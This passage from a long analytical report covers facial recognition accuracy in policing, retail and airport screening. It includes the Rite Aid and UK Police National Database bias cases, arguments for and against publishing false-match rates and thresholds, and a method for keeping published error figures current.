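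According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy or ask the vendors about it before using it, although one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The company set no effective minimum standard for photographs and trained employees poorly. It did not regularly test the system's accuracy once it was running, and had no procedure for recording how often alerts were false or what employees did about them. The FTC also found that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones.

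Some of the errors would have been obvious from the alerts alone. Over five days, a single watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. No one could visit that many stores in that time, so almost all of these alerts must have been false. An employee who counted alerts per image once a week could have found the image and deleted it, without knowing who any of the customers were.

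Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It disagreed with the allegations, saying that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation began.

In some cases in British shops, staff may have made the mistake rather than the software. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in south London took away Warren Rajah's shopping and ordered him to leave. Sainsbury's and its supplier, Facewatch, both said that the alert was for another customer and that staff had approached the wrong man. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to find out that he was not on its list. He received an apology and a £75 voucher.

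Byron Long, 66, learned at a B&M store in Cardiff that the shop had barred him over an alleged theft of £75 worth of goods. CCTV showed that on that visit he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch called this human error too. If staff put Long on the watchlist by mistake, the system may have recognised him correctly. Neither his case nor Rajah's would then count towards the FPIR, so even an FPIR of zero would not have protected them.

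### How many wrongful arrests are known

The United States has no official count of wrongful arrests after facial recognition. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported eight, none of them in New York City. The Legal Aid Society has seen seven in New York, which brings the total to 15. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent almost six months in jail after a false match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Her case raises the count to at least 16 by late 2026.

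This count is a minimum, because a case becomes known only if the suspect or a lawyer learns that the police used facial recognition, which police reports often leave out. The suspect also needs proof of innocence, such as Williams's phone data, and then has to tell a reporter or sue. Someone held overnight and released without charge may never learn about the search. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner counts as a success for the system. Gaps in New York's record keeping make such cases even harder to find.

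The count is also little help in estimating the risk per search, because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests. If only one wrongful arrest in ten becomes known, the true total is about 160.

Britain has had cases too. *Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, by the blogger rawveg, describes how police came to the door of Alvi Choudhury, 26, on a working day and arrested him.

### The case for the police

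Police forces mainly reply that a match is only a lead and that failing to identify an offender also harms people. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) makes both points, and states that the investigating officer considers all the evidence and follows up reasonable enquiries, as in any other case.

The first reply is strongest for live facial recognition, where officers can usually check a person's identity on the spot. In a statement in Computer Weekly, police said that the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales. That is plausible for live alerts, but a force would know it about retrospective searches only if it had followed up every lead, which Police Scotland, for one, had not done.

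Many American police forces have ignored the rule that a match is only a lead. The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In the eight wrongful arrests, ordinary police work such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos would have cleared the suspect. This supports the police view that proper checks work, but it also shows that the rule gives little protection unless someone enforces it.

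The evidence for the second reply is mostly about speed and individual cases. The Home Office cites a South Wales study in which identifications took about 14 days without facial recognition and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police used facial recognition on CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021. A fair account of harm has to include the possibility that he might have attacked someone else during a two-week delay.

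In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), the Home Office said the technology helps to catch "thousands" of dangerous criminals a year. Weighing this against the wrongful arrests would require knowing how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, and how many innocent people they investigated in the process. This comparison would not settle the matter for some opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate, as Guariglia (2025) explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

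Some safeguards miss more offenders than others. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.80 would miss about five of the 500 suspects who are on file. Reviewers who do no better than the passport staff would miss far more. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest need not lose any of them, because the police keep the lead while they look for that evidence. Looking for it takes time, and a dangerous suspect may use that time to escape or attack someone. But arresting the wrong person also gives the real offender time. In Williams's case, that was at least the two days Williams spent in jail.

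## Why false-match figures are withheld

Nobody has collected some of the figures needed to weigh these harms. Police forces, government departments and vendors hold others. They may call a figure a trade secret or a state secret, or argue that criminals could use it. They may also fear that publishing it would embarrass them or oblige them to use the system less. Often they give no reason, because no rule requires them to publish.

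### Figures that nobody has collected

Police Scotland could not have published an error rate for its searches, because it never recorded which leads were right. The best excuse for not keeping such records is that it can be hard to find out which matches are correct. This is particularly hard for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. At more than 250 airports, its machines compare a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. A false match lets an impostor through, and the TSA cannot expect the impostor to report the error.

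*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the federal privacy watchdog PCLOB, found that the TSA had no count of the impostors it had caught and no estimate of how many it had missed. The staff thought facial recognition was very likely an improvement on manual checks but could not work out how much it added to security.

Estimating how many impostors are missed requires a test in which volunteers carry other people's documents and try to get past the machines and the officers. The PCLOB staff recommended testing both and reporting the results to oversight bodies and, to some extent, to the public. The difficulty of establishing ground truth justifies leaving missed impostors out of the daily log, but it doesn't justify failing to run a test or to count the impostors who were caught.

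### What the test of the Police National Database found

In the best-documented British case, the figures existed for more than a year before the public saw them. They come from a test of Cognitec software released in 2020, which police forces use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs and is searched around 25,000 times a month. The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023, while it was working to increase the number of searches significantly. The test's stated aim did not require anyone but the forces to see the results. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2025) said the aim was to let forces assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

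The National Physical Laboratory used the same 401 recruits and 180,000 custody photographs as in its later test of Corsight, but searched with still pictures instead of video. The stills included custody-style portraits, selfies, and snapshots from a phone or camera. The overall FPIR was 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, but the rate differed greatly between groups.

The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 searches for people in each group. If half of the people sought are on file, 9.9% of the 500 who are not gives 49.5 misleading searches for Black women. The percentages in brackets are the share of searches with a match that returned only a stranger.

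| Person sought | FPIR at 0.80 | Misleading searches, half on file | Misleading searches, one in ten on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 13.5 (2.7%) | 24 (20%) |
| White | 0.04% | 0.2 (0.04%) | 0.4 (0.4%) |
| Asian | 4.0% | 20 (3.9%) | 36 (27%) |
| Black | 5.5% | 27.5 (5.3%) | 49.5 (33%) |
| Black women | 9.9% | 49.5 (9.1%) | 89 (47%) |

If only one in ten of the people searched for were on file, nearly half of the matches for Black women would be wrong, compared with one in 250 for white people.

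All of these rates apply to a threshold of 0.80, which the laboratory chose because it was within the range that police might use and produced enough errors to compare the groups. At 0.85, the rate for Black women was 1.2% and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black people on file, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. At 0.70, it returned a stranger in 72% of searches for Black women and 8% of searches for white men.

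The rate for white people is the least certain in the table. It corresponds to about one false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so its standard error is as large as the rate. Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times more common for Black women than for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). The gap is certainly real, but one more false match for a white woman would have changed the ratio a lot. Ethnicity alone does not explain the pattern, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

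These errors put the stranger on file at risk rather than the person in the picture, and the two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory also calculated which strangers would be returned if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but, at a threshold of 0.70, would make up 9% of the strangers ranked first in the search results.

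That calculation used the laboratory's balanced set of photographs. The real database is about 100 times larger, and its make-up is probably closer to that of the arrest figures. If its make-up matched those figures exactly, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, against 30,000 in the test, and about 16 million of white people, against 60,000. If every false match were also between people of the same ethnic group and, for Black women, the same sex, the exact scaling formula would give a much higher FPIR at 0.80 for both groups, about 49% for Black women and 10% for white people. The ratio between them would shrink from about 250 to about five. These are rough estimates, and only a test on the full database could replace them with measured rates.

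### Fourteen months of silence

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on internal police documents. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

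The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, alongside the launch of a consultation on police use of the technology (Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, 2025). Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes the report as "tucked into an announcement" about expanding that use. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

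By September 2024, the results were firm enough for police chiefs to change a national setting because of them, so they were firm enough to show to the regulator in confidence. The delay might be defended on the grounds that the laboratory's final report is dated October 2025 and publishing provisional results can mislead, but that would not justify keeping them from the regulator. Nor would it explain why the Home Office's summary mentions reissued training and guidance but not that the police had raised the threshold and lowered it again, which the public learned from journalists.

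The forces' complaint still deserves consideration, because a search that returns nothing may leave a rapist unidentified, while a wrong lead does little harm if a reviewer rejects it. How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing matches were right. In the laboratory test, raising the software's threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of its correct matches. If police images behaved like the laboratory's and both police settings lay in that range, the higher setting kept nearly all of the correct matches. Of the 56 searches per 100 that originally returned matches, at most about 15 could then have included a correct one, and at least about 41 returned only strangers.

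The police images may well be much worse than the laboratory's, so that the higher threshold threw away many correct matches with low scores. Checking what became of a few hundred of the lost leads would show whether this happened. If it did, the success rate measured on the laboratory's clear photographs does not apply to police searches, yet the Home Office publicised that rate. According to its summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police", if that person is on file. The summary gives no false-match rate for the same setting, and says only that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

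Pete Fussey, the former reviewer of London's trials, asked Wilding and Boffey whether facial recognition only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. The reversal suggests that the forces found the biased setting more useful, but it doesn't show that they were right, because they counted all leads rather than just the correct ones.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but it can be estimated from the summary's figure of "over 99%". In the laboratory's results, the software found 97.4% of people at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a setting that finds over 99% must be about 0.80 or lower. The disparities at the setting in use are therefore about the same as those in the table, or larger, at least for photographs like the laboratory's.

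Outsiders still cannot interpret the later figures. CaraComp reports that 74% of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026, compared with the 56% that the forces fought to restore. The threshold may have fallen further, the images may have improved, or the inspectorate may have counted differently. Anyone who knew the threshold on both dates could rule out at least one of these explanations.

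### The government's reply and the replacement software

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously, and repeated that a person reviews every result. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but the police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a wrong match. The inspectorate later found that some investigators did not check matches properly.

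The government's main answer is new software from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same pictures, the right person always scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores would have given no errors for any group in the test. Cognitec's result was much worse because its scores for correct and false matches overlapped.

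The result still comes from 401 people. By the 3/n rule, finding no false matches in 3,914 searches could mean a true rate as high as 0.08% for a list of 180,000, and the real limit is higher because the same recruits were searched for repeatedly. For a list of 19 million photographs, the 0.08% limit scales up to about 8% of searches. Poor images could also close the gap between the two sets of scores, and police would then have to choose between misses and false matches again.

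With a loose setting, a smaller disparity would probably return. At a threshold where Idemia's software wrongly matched 2% of all searches for people not on the list, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups.

The choice of setting therefore matters as much as the choice of software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that settings will be based on the laboratory's evidence and "other available sources", and that the service will be monitored in use. It also says the police can consider changing the national settings as a matter of operational policy. This discretion is sensible if monitoring reveals a problem, but it would also allow a repeat of October 2024, when forces wanted more leads and the setting was changed without the public knowing.

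In December 2025, Jones expected operational testing of the replacement to begin early in 2026. But in November 2026 the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests the old software was in use for at least part of its inspection.

### What a threshold gives away, and what an error rate does

The best argument for keeping a threshold secret is that knowing it helps people avoid identification. Suppose a burglar has a copy of the software that the police use. He could photograph himself in various hats and glasses and score each picture against his own custody photograph, but he could tell which disguises were good enough only if he knew that the police ignore scores below, say, 0.80.

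To exploit a published threshold, a burglar would need the right version of the right software, because scores from one product are useless for another. He would also have to predict the angle and lighting of the camera that filmed him. In any case, he could try to make his score as low as possible without knowing the threshold. Organised criminals or a foreign intelligence service might manage all this and gain something from knowing the exact number, so the argument for withholding it has some merit. But British authorities have published thresholds for live systems, where a wanted person has more opportunity to prepare. Essex Police disclose that their threshold is 55, and the Home Office published the 0.64 it used at Holyhead.

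An error rate reveals much less. Knowing that 2.7% of searches for people who are not on file return a false match does not help the burglar lower his own score. The TPIR is slightly more useful to him, since it is his chance of being recognised, but it does not show him how to change it.

| What the police might publish | What someone trying to avoid a match could learn |
|---|---|
| FPIR, or the share of alerts that were wrong | Almost nothing |
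| TPIR | The chance of being missed, but not how to increase it |
| Threshold | A target for testing disguises, if they have the software |
| Results for a particular disguise or forged document | A method that works |

A force that needs to hide its threshold could publish the FPIR and TPIR measured at that threshold, with the size of the list. A reader with the laboratory's full table could then estimate the threshold, as the "over 99%" figure shows, so the force would have to decide whether hiding the exact setting was worth leaving the public without a false-match rate. Withholding the rate seems hard to justify for a retrospective search of CCTV stills.

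The balance is different when the system checks a claimed identity. An impostor at an airport wants a false match, so the FMR is a rough guide to their chance of success. Publishing a rate of one random stranger in 100,000 would probably put impostors off, while publishing a rate of one in 50 would invite them to try. A breakdown by age or ethnicity would show which impostors had the best odds. But a serious impostor borrows the passport of someone who looks similar, and the average rate for random pairs is a poor guide to that person's chances.

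### Classified results at American airports

The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, has published a fair amount about its face matching. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the department released results from tests in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers, and said it was presenting more information than ever before. According to MeriTalk, the TSA's machines matched white volunteers more than 99% of the time and Black volunteers 98% of the time. Both figures measure how often the machines match people using their own documents, which determines how often an honest traveller has to wait for an officer to check the document by hand, and both would be just as high if the machines accepted every impostor.

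For false matches, the PCLOB staff had to rely on NIST's laboratory tests of the same algorithms. Those tests give a false-positive rate of 0.001% or less for one-to-one checks. The TSA is trying out one-to-many searches at ten airports, comparing travellers with a gallery of participants expected that day. For these searches, the tests give a rate of 0.3%, but NIST fixes that rate for its best-known ranking, so it is probably a chosen setting rather than a finding about the software.

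The TSA's own false-match rate may well be much lower. If the 0.3% applies to a gallery of 1.6 million, the same setting with a gallery of 2,000 travellers would wrongly match about one in 270,000 people who are not in the gallery. In that case, the lack of an official figure makes the TSA's system look less accurate than it is.

The staff's figures for differences between groups are also hard to interpret. The staff put the gap in one-to-one false-positive rates between the best and worst groups at about 0.1%, the smallest of any algorithm NIST tested. But 0.1% is 100 times the overall rate of 0.001%. Either one group has a rate about 100 times the average, or the two figures come from different settings. Publishing the threshold used for each figure would show which explanation is correct.

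In a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general described an audit, announced in January 2025, of how far the TSA's facial recognition improves screening while protecting passengers' privacy (Cuffari, 2025). The inspector general's 2026 report on the airport technology, OIG-26-27, includes test results that are partly classified.

This is the strongest argument for secrecy. If auditors got through a checkpoint with a particular kind of forged licence, publishing the details or naming the airports that did badly would help others do the same until the TSA had fixed the weakness. The overall rate at checkpoints is less sensitive, but publishing it could still do harm, and a very bad rate might reasonably stay secret, but only until the TSA had improved it. The argument doesn't apply to the rate at which the system turns away honest travellers, which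 the department publishes.

Secrecy also removes the public pressure to fix what the auditors find. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports on a different classified audit by the same office, in which investigators tried to smuggle simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They found serious vulnerabilities, and the TSA had still not responded five months later. The delay became public only because congressional staff received internal messages about it. That audit did not involve faces, but a classified finding about impostors could go unanswered in the same way. A classified result therefore needs at least one reader outside the agency who can demand an answer by a set date.

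### Trade secrets and contracts

A vendor can publish how often its software makes mistakes without revealing how it works. It has a good reason to keep the network design and training photographs secret, because they cost money to develop or collect and a competitor could copy them. Error rates don't reveal either, just as car makers can publish fuel consumption while keeping their engine designs secret. Face recognition companies already submit their algorithms to NIST, which publishes the error rates under the companies' names, so disclosure evidently doesn't threaten the industry as a whole.

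In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales, the manufacturer would not reveal details of the data it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal found this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to find out whether the software was biased. The force had never checked, though it could have done so without the training data by testing the software on people whose identity it knew.

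The National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's software for the police in London and South Wales. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. NEC's New Zealand website hosts a copy, which suggests that companies do not treat error rates as a trade secret when they think a test reflects well on them.

Vendors also publish accuracy figures in their sales material, but their contracts may disclaim responsibility for those figures. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a study of American police face recognition, found that the company FaceFirst advertised an accuracy of 95% but, in its contract with a public agency in San Diego, disclaimed liability for failing to reach that figure. One of Rite Aid's suppliers likewise disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

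Vendors may have honest reasons for such disclaimers. They do not control the customer's cameras, watchlist photographs or threshold, and any of these can make a good algorithm perform badly. But if a vendor cannot promise 95% for those reasons, the customer has no reason to expect it. A fairer contract would guarantee a maximum FPIR and a minimum TPIR for a stated threshold, list size and image quality, and leave the customer responsible for everything else. The customer could then test the system against those figures before paying in full.

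CaraComp's website currently advertises an accuracy figure with little supporting evidence. In an article on the British inspectorate, the company warns that a match is only a lead. Above the article, an unnamed "Security Team Lead" praises the product for identifying faces across millions of images "with 99.5% accuracy". The testimonial does not define accuracy. If it means the share of listed people found, Cognitec's software also reached 99.5% at a threshold of 0.75, but at that threshold it wrongly matched 13% of searches for people who were not on file. Beside the claim, CaraComp offers a refund within seven days. A buyer would need known faces and a planned test to discover a poor false-match rate in that time.

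### When no rule requires publication

Most owners never need these arguments, because nobody can make them publish their figures. In the Police National Database case, the regulator was in regular contact with the Home Office but did not learn of the bias for over a year. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, said after the disclosure that "meaningful oversight requires transparency and the timely publication of relevant research".

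Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gap. Greater Manchester Police took two days to answer one, but in the United States getting an answer has sometimes required a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for a report on tests of face and iris recognition at the border. The report showed that neither had performed at a "satisfactory" level, according to EPIC's *Inspector General Report* (2018). Requests work only for public bodies, and only when the person asking already suspects that a figure exists.

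Letting owners decide whether to publish makes the published figures misleading. Suppose ten police forces use identical systems, and each can expect one false alert a year. By chance, three or four of them will have none in a given year. If only those forces publish, the system will appear to make no mistakes, even though every published figure is true.

Owners do sometimes publish unflattering results. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* made the Corsight test public, including the high false-positive rates for Black women at low thresholds. The Home Office eventually released the full Cognitec test, with the breakdown by group that allowed others to criticise it. It released favourable results for Idemia on the same day, which must have made the decision easier.

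Compulsory publication could discourage testing, because a police force that has to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look. A duty to publish would therefore work poorly without a duty to test. An official might also argue that a bad figure that leads to a quiet correction is better than no figure, but the Police National Database is an awkward example for this argument, since the quiet correction there lasted about a month.

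The British government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to legislate and to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Whether anyone will have to publish a false-match rate will depend on those standards.

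## Why published figures go out of date and how to keep them current

A published false-match rate describes one version of the software at one threshold, with a particular watchlist, set of cameras and crowd. Police forces and vendors keep changing these conditions, and the old figure usually stays online after it is no longer accurate.

### How each change moves the error rate

| Change | False alerts per person scanned | Listed people missed | What to do with the old figure |
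|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Fewer | More | Look up the new threshold in the full test results |
| Longer list | More, roughly in proportion | About the same in live use | Rescale it |
| Older reference photographs | About the same | More | Re-test |
| New software version | Usually fewer, sometimes more | Usually fewer, sometimes more | Re-test |
| Worse cameras or lighting | Either way | Usually more | Re-test |
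| Different crowd | Either way | Either way | Recalculate from the results for each group, or re-test |

Small changes can together raise the rate of false alerts considerably, even if the software stays the same. If a force doubles its list and lowers Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points, each change roughly doubles the rate, so one in 57,000 becomes about one in 14,000.

A new version can change the rate far more than that. Computer Weekly reports that older versions of NEC's live software wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000 with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The next version, at a threshold of 0.6, wrongly flagged one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000, which is equivalent to about one in 20,000 with a list of 3,000. A force that installed the new version but kept quoting the old figure would have overstated its error rate about twentyfold.

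An update can also make results worse if the operator keeps the same threshold. Scores depend on the algorithm, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, so a threshold of 0.80 may be stricter or looser after the update.

Older photographs mainly cause misses. The laboratory's photographs of its recruits were hours old, whereas Jennings acknowledges that some of the images Essex Police use may be years old. He also cites a European Union report that found a greater risk of misses when a photograph of a child is more than five years old. A stranger is probably about as likely to resemble an old photograph as a new one, so the FPIR should barely change. But the share of alerts that are wrong still rises, because the misses reduce the number of correct alerts.

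The makeup of the crowd can change the false-match rate considerably, even when the software, threshold and list stay the same. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.70, about 34% of searches for unlisted people returned a false match when each combination of ethnicity and gender counted equally. The figure fell to 15% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the population of England and Wales, and to 13% when it reweighted them to match arrests.

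The effect of poor images is harder to predict. They can lower the scores of correct matches, but two of the Essex false alerts came from very small image files, which suggests that poor images can also make strangers look alike. The laboratory warns that a change in image quality may require a new threshold.

### Old figures that make systems look worse, or better

Cognitec released version 5.5 of its software in 2020, and the Police National Database was still using it when the Home Office published the test in December 2025. By then the company was selling version 5.9. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, said several upgrades had made the software more accurate and much less biased. NIST's tests support this to some extent. The FMR for West African women aged 65 and over,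 the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one submitted in 2024.

The complaint is fair about the current product, and a buyer today should not judge version 5.9 by a test of version 5.5. But the police were still running the old version, so the test was up to date for anyone whose photograph was in the database. In November 2026 the Home Office said that forces could begin rolling out the replacement algorithm "from next year". Until they do, the test of the 2020 software is the relevant one for their searches.

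The opposite mistake is to credit an old installation with the results of new software. The police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before they stopped using it in 2025, Biometric Update reports. Cognitec's newer test results would have made the force's searches look more accurate than they were. Readers of the NYPD's policy could make a similar mistake. The policy names the makers of the department's software, DataWorks Plus and Idemia, and cites "major improvements" that NIST has found in face recognition over the last half decade. It gives no version, threshold or error rate, so a reader cannot tell how much of that improvement applies to the NYPD's software.

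Essex Police's equality assessment of February 2026 still includes results from July 2022 that Corsight supplied. The assessment presents them as evidence from the time of purchase and also describes the two newer studies. The claim that Corsight had the lowest "bias differential" of any algorithm tested can only describe the algorithms of 2022. The newer laboratory figures have aged too, since they appear to predate the changes that Corsight made after the force's pause.

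A figure can also be wrong because it belongs to another product. Essex Police said they would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from tests of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

POST's April 2026 briefing for Parliament says that the error rate of live facial recognition can increase "by up to 9.3%" outside a testing environment. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* traces this figure to NIST results from 2020, which compared how well algorithms matched mugshots and photographs taken "in the wild". Both sets of results came from laboratory tests, and they measure how often the software recognises people, not how often it raises false alerts in the street. The old figure probably makes current live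 systems look worse than they are. Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing* (2026), a summary for people who work in criminal justice, repeats it.

The same briefing attributes London's 2024–25 results to a threshold of 0.6. But the Metropolitan Police's annual report, which Biometric Update quotes, gives 0.64 from July 2024, so the stricter setting must have applied for most or all of the period. A force that chose 0.6 because of the briefing should expect more false alerts than London had.

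Fingerprint buyers had to rely on old results for much longer. According to NIST's *Exemplar One-to-Many* (2025), NIST ran large one-to-many fingerprint tests in 2003 and 2012. It published no more such results until September 2025, and the first new ones covered only two companies, Tech5 and Innovatrics. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, Ameya Bhagwat of Tech5 said that customers consult these tests when choosing systems for passports and elections. Evaldas Borcovas of Neurotechnology, another fingerprint company, told Biometric Update that many tenders had relied on the 2012 results.

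A buyer in 2024 might therefore have rejected a company for weaknesses it had fixed years earlier, or chosen one that had barely improved since 2012. A company founded after 2012 had no result. These complaints come from vendors, and both companies did well in the new tests, but the speed of change supports the complaints. Within months of its September submission, Innovatrics submitted another algorithm that cut its miss rate in index-finger searches to 0.05%, a sixth of the earlier rate. NIST now tests algorithms whenever developers submit them, and its *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluations (TEs)* lists 13 submissions from 11 developers.

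### Why updating lags

Updating the software can be a large job. A new version may not be able to read the old version's templates, and the operator then has to recompute them from the original images. For the Police National Database, that would mean processing about 19 million photographs. NIST asks fingerprint developers to declare which older versions' templates their new software can reuse.

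Testing also costs money. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no direct arrests. Most of that presumably paid for running the system rather than measuring its errors, but a force with a tight budget may be reluctant to pay for another test with volunteers after every update.

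Customers can most easily get a system tested before they sign a contract, while vendors are competing for the sale. The Home Office tested bidders' algorithms and scored them before it chose Idemia. Once the system is running, customers have less leverage unless the contract requires further tests. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators should limit how long each version can be used. A limit would have ended use of the old software in New South Wales sooner, but its replacement would also have needed a test. A contract could require test results for each new version before it goes live.

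Outsiders often don't know that the software has changed, so they don't know to press for a new test. The NYPD says only that it updates its algorithms periodically "as necessary". Anyone who finds a NIST result for an Idemia algorithm cannot tell whether that algorithm is the one the NYPD uses.

Often nobody has the job of withdrawing an old figure. In Essex, Corsight writes the software, Digital Barriers supplies it, the police set the threshold and the National Physical Laboratory measured the error rate. Each can change something that makes the published rate wrong, or learn that it is wrong, without being responsible for correcting it. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, described the police in England and Wales as "marking their own homework". Jennings writes that until very recently there was no nationally agreed standard or mandatory test, so each force had to ask its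 supplier for evidence.

Publishing once a year adds a further delay. The Metropolitan Police's pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon ended in March 2026. When Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, asked for information about the pilot, the force said it would publish this in its annual report around October. By then, the pilot's first results would be a year old.

### A procedure for keeping a figure current

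The first step is to attach the software version, the threshold, the list size and the date to the figure itself. For Corsight, a usable version would be:

> Corsight Apollo 4 produced about one false alert per 57,000 unlisted people at threshold 55 with a list of 1,800 images. This rate is scaled from a list of 180,000 images. The video dates from July and August 2022, and the test from May 2025.

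Without the date of the video, readers can mistake a report published in March 2026 for a test of that year's cameras. Stating the list size would also have made it harder for Essex Police to equate "less than 0.2%" with one in 57,000.

Next, the force should list the changes that make the figure invalid. It should re-test whenever it adopts a new software version, new cameras or new rules for accepting photographs, or when camera settings change, as when Corsight changed the minimum width of a face. A new threshold or list size doesn't require a re-test if the original test covered the new threshold and the software follows the usual scaling rule. In that case, the force can recalculate the rate and publish it on the day of the change. The force should also set an expiry date for the figure, perhaps a year after the test, because crowds and photographs change over time even if the system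 does not.

For a re-test, the National Physical Laboratory could run the old and new versions of a product on the 2022 material it already uses. The comparison would be particularly efficient because the people, lighting and watchlist would be identical. It could not show the effect of new cameras or older photographs, so a force would still need fresh volunteers from time to time.

### How many scans it takes to notice a change

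Between tests, a force can watch for an increase in false alerts. Suppose the rate starts at one in 57,000 and the force wants to know if it doubles. In 570,000 scans, it should expect ten false alerts if nothing has changed and 20 if the rate has doubled. Both counts will vary by chance. If false alerts are independent, the chance of exactly k of them when the average is m follows the Poisson formula:

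P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Adding up the chances for 17 or more gives 2.7% when the average is ten and 78% when it is 20. A force that investigates whenever it counts at least 17 would therefore catch a doubling nearly four times in five, and would investigate for nothing about 3% of the time. With fewer scans, the check is much weaker:

| Scans | False alerts expected | Investigate at | Chance of investigating for nothing | Chance of catching a doubling |
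|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 285,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 570,000 | 10 | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 1.14 million | 20 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

At Essex's average of about 34,000 faces per deployment, 570,000 scans would take 17 deployments. The Croydon pilot would have fallen slightly short, having scanned almost half a million faces in six months. A 3% chance of a needless investigation in one such period becomes about a 24% chance of at least one over ten periods.

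If the list changes during the period, the force has to adjust the expected number. Suppose it scans 300,000 faces with a list of 1,800 and another 270,000 with a list of 3,600. It should then expect 5.3 false alerts from the first part and 9.5 from the second, or nearly 15 in total. A count of 17 would be unremarkable, since the force would get 17 or more almost one time in three even if the software had not changed.

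The starting rate also has to suit the place where the system is used. Jennings reports that by February 2026 Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces and recorded four false alerts, or about one in 650,000. Scaled to the force's average list of 2,000 images, the laboratory's result is about one in 51,000, which would have meant about 50 false alerts. Chance variation in the street count cannot explain a gap that large. But the laboratory's rate rested on only three volunteers, none of them white, and the crowds and watchlists in Essex probably both include a larger share of white people than the laboratory's did. Many faces in the street may also be too blurred or turned too far away to match anyone.

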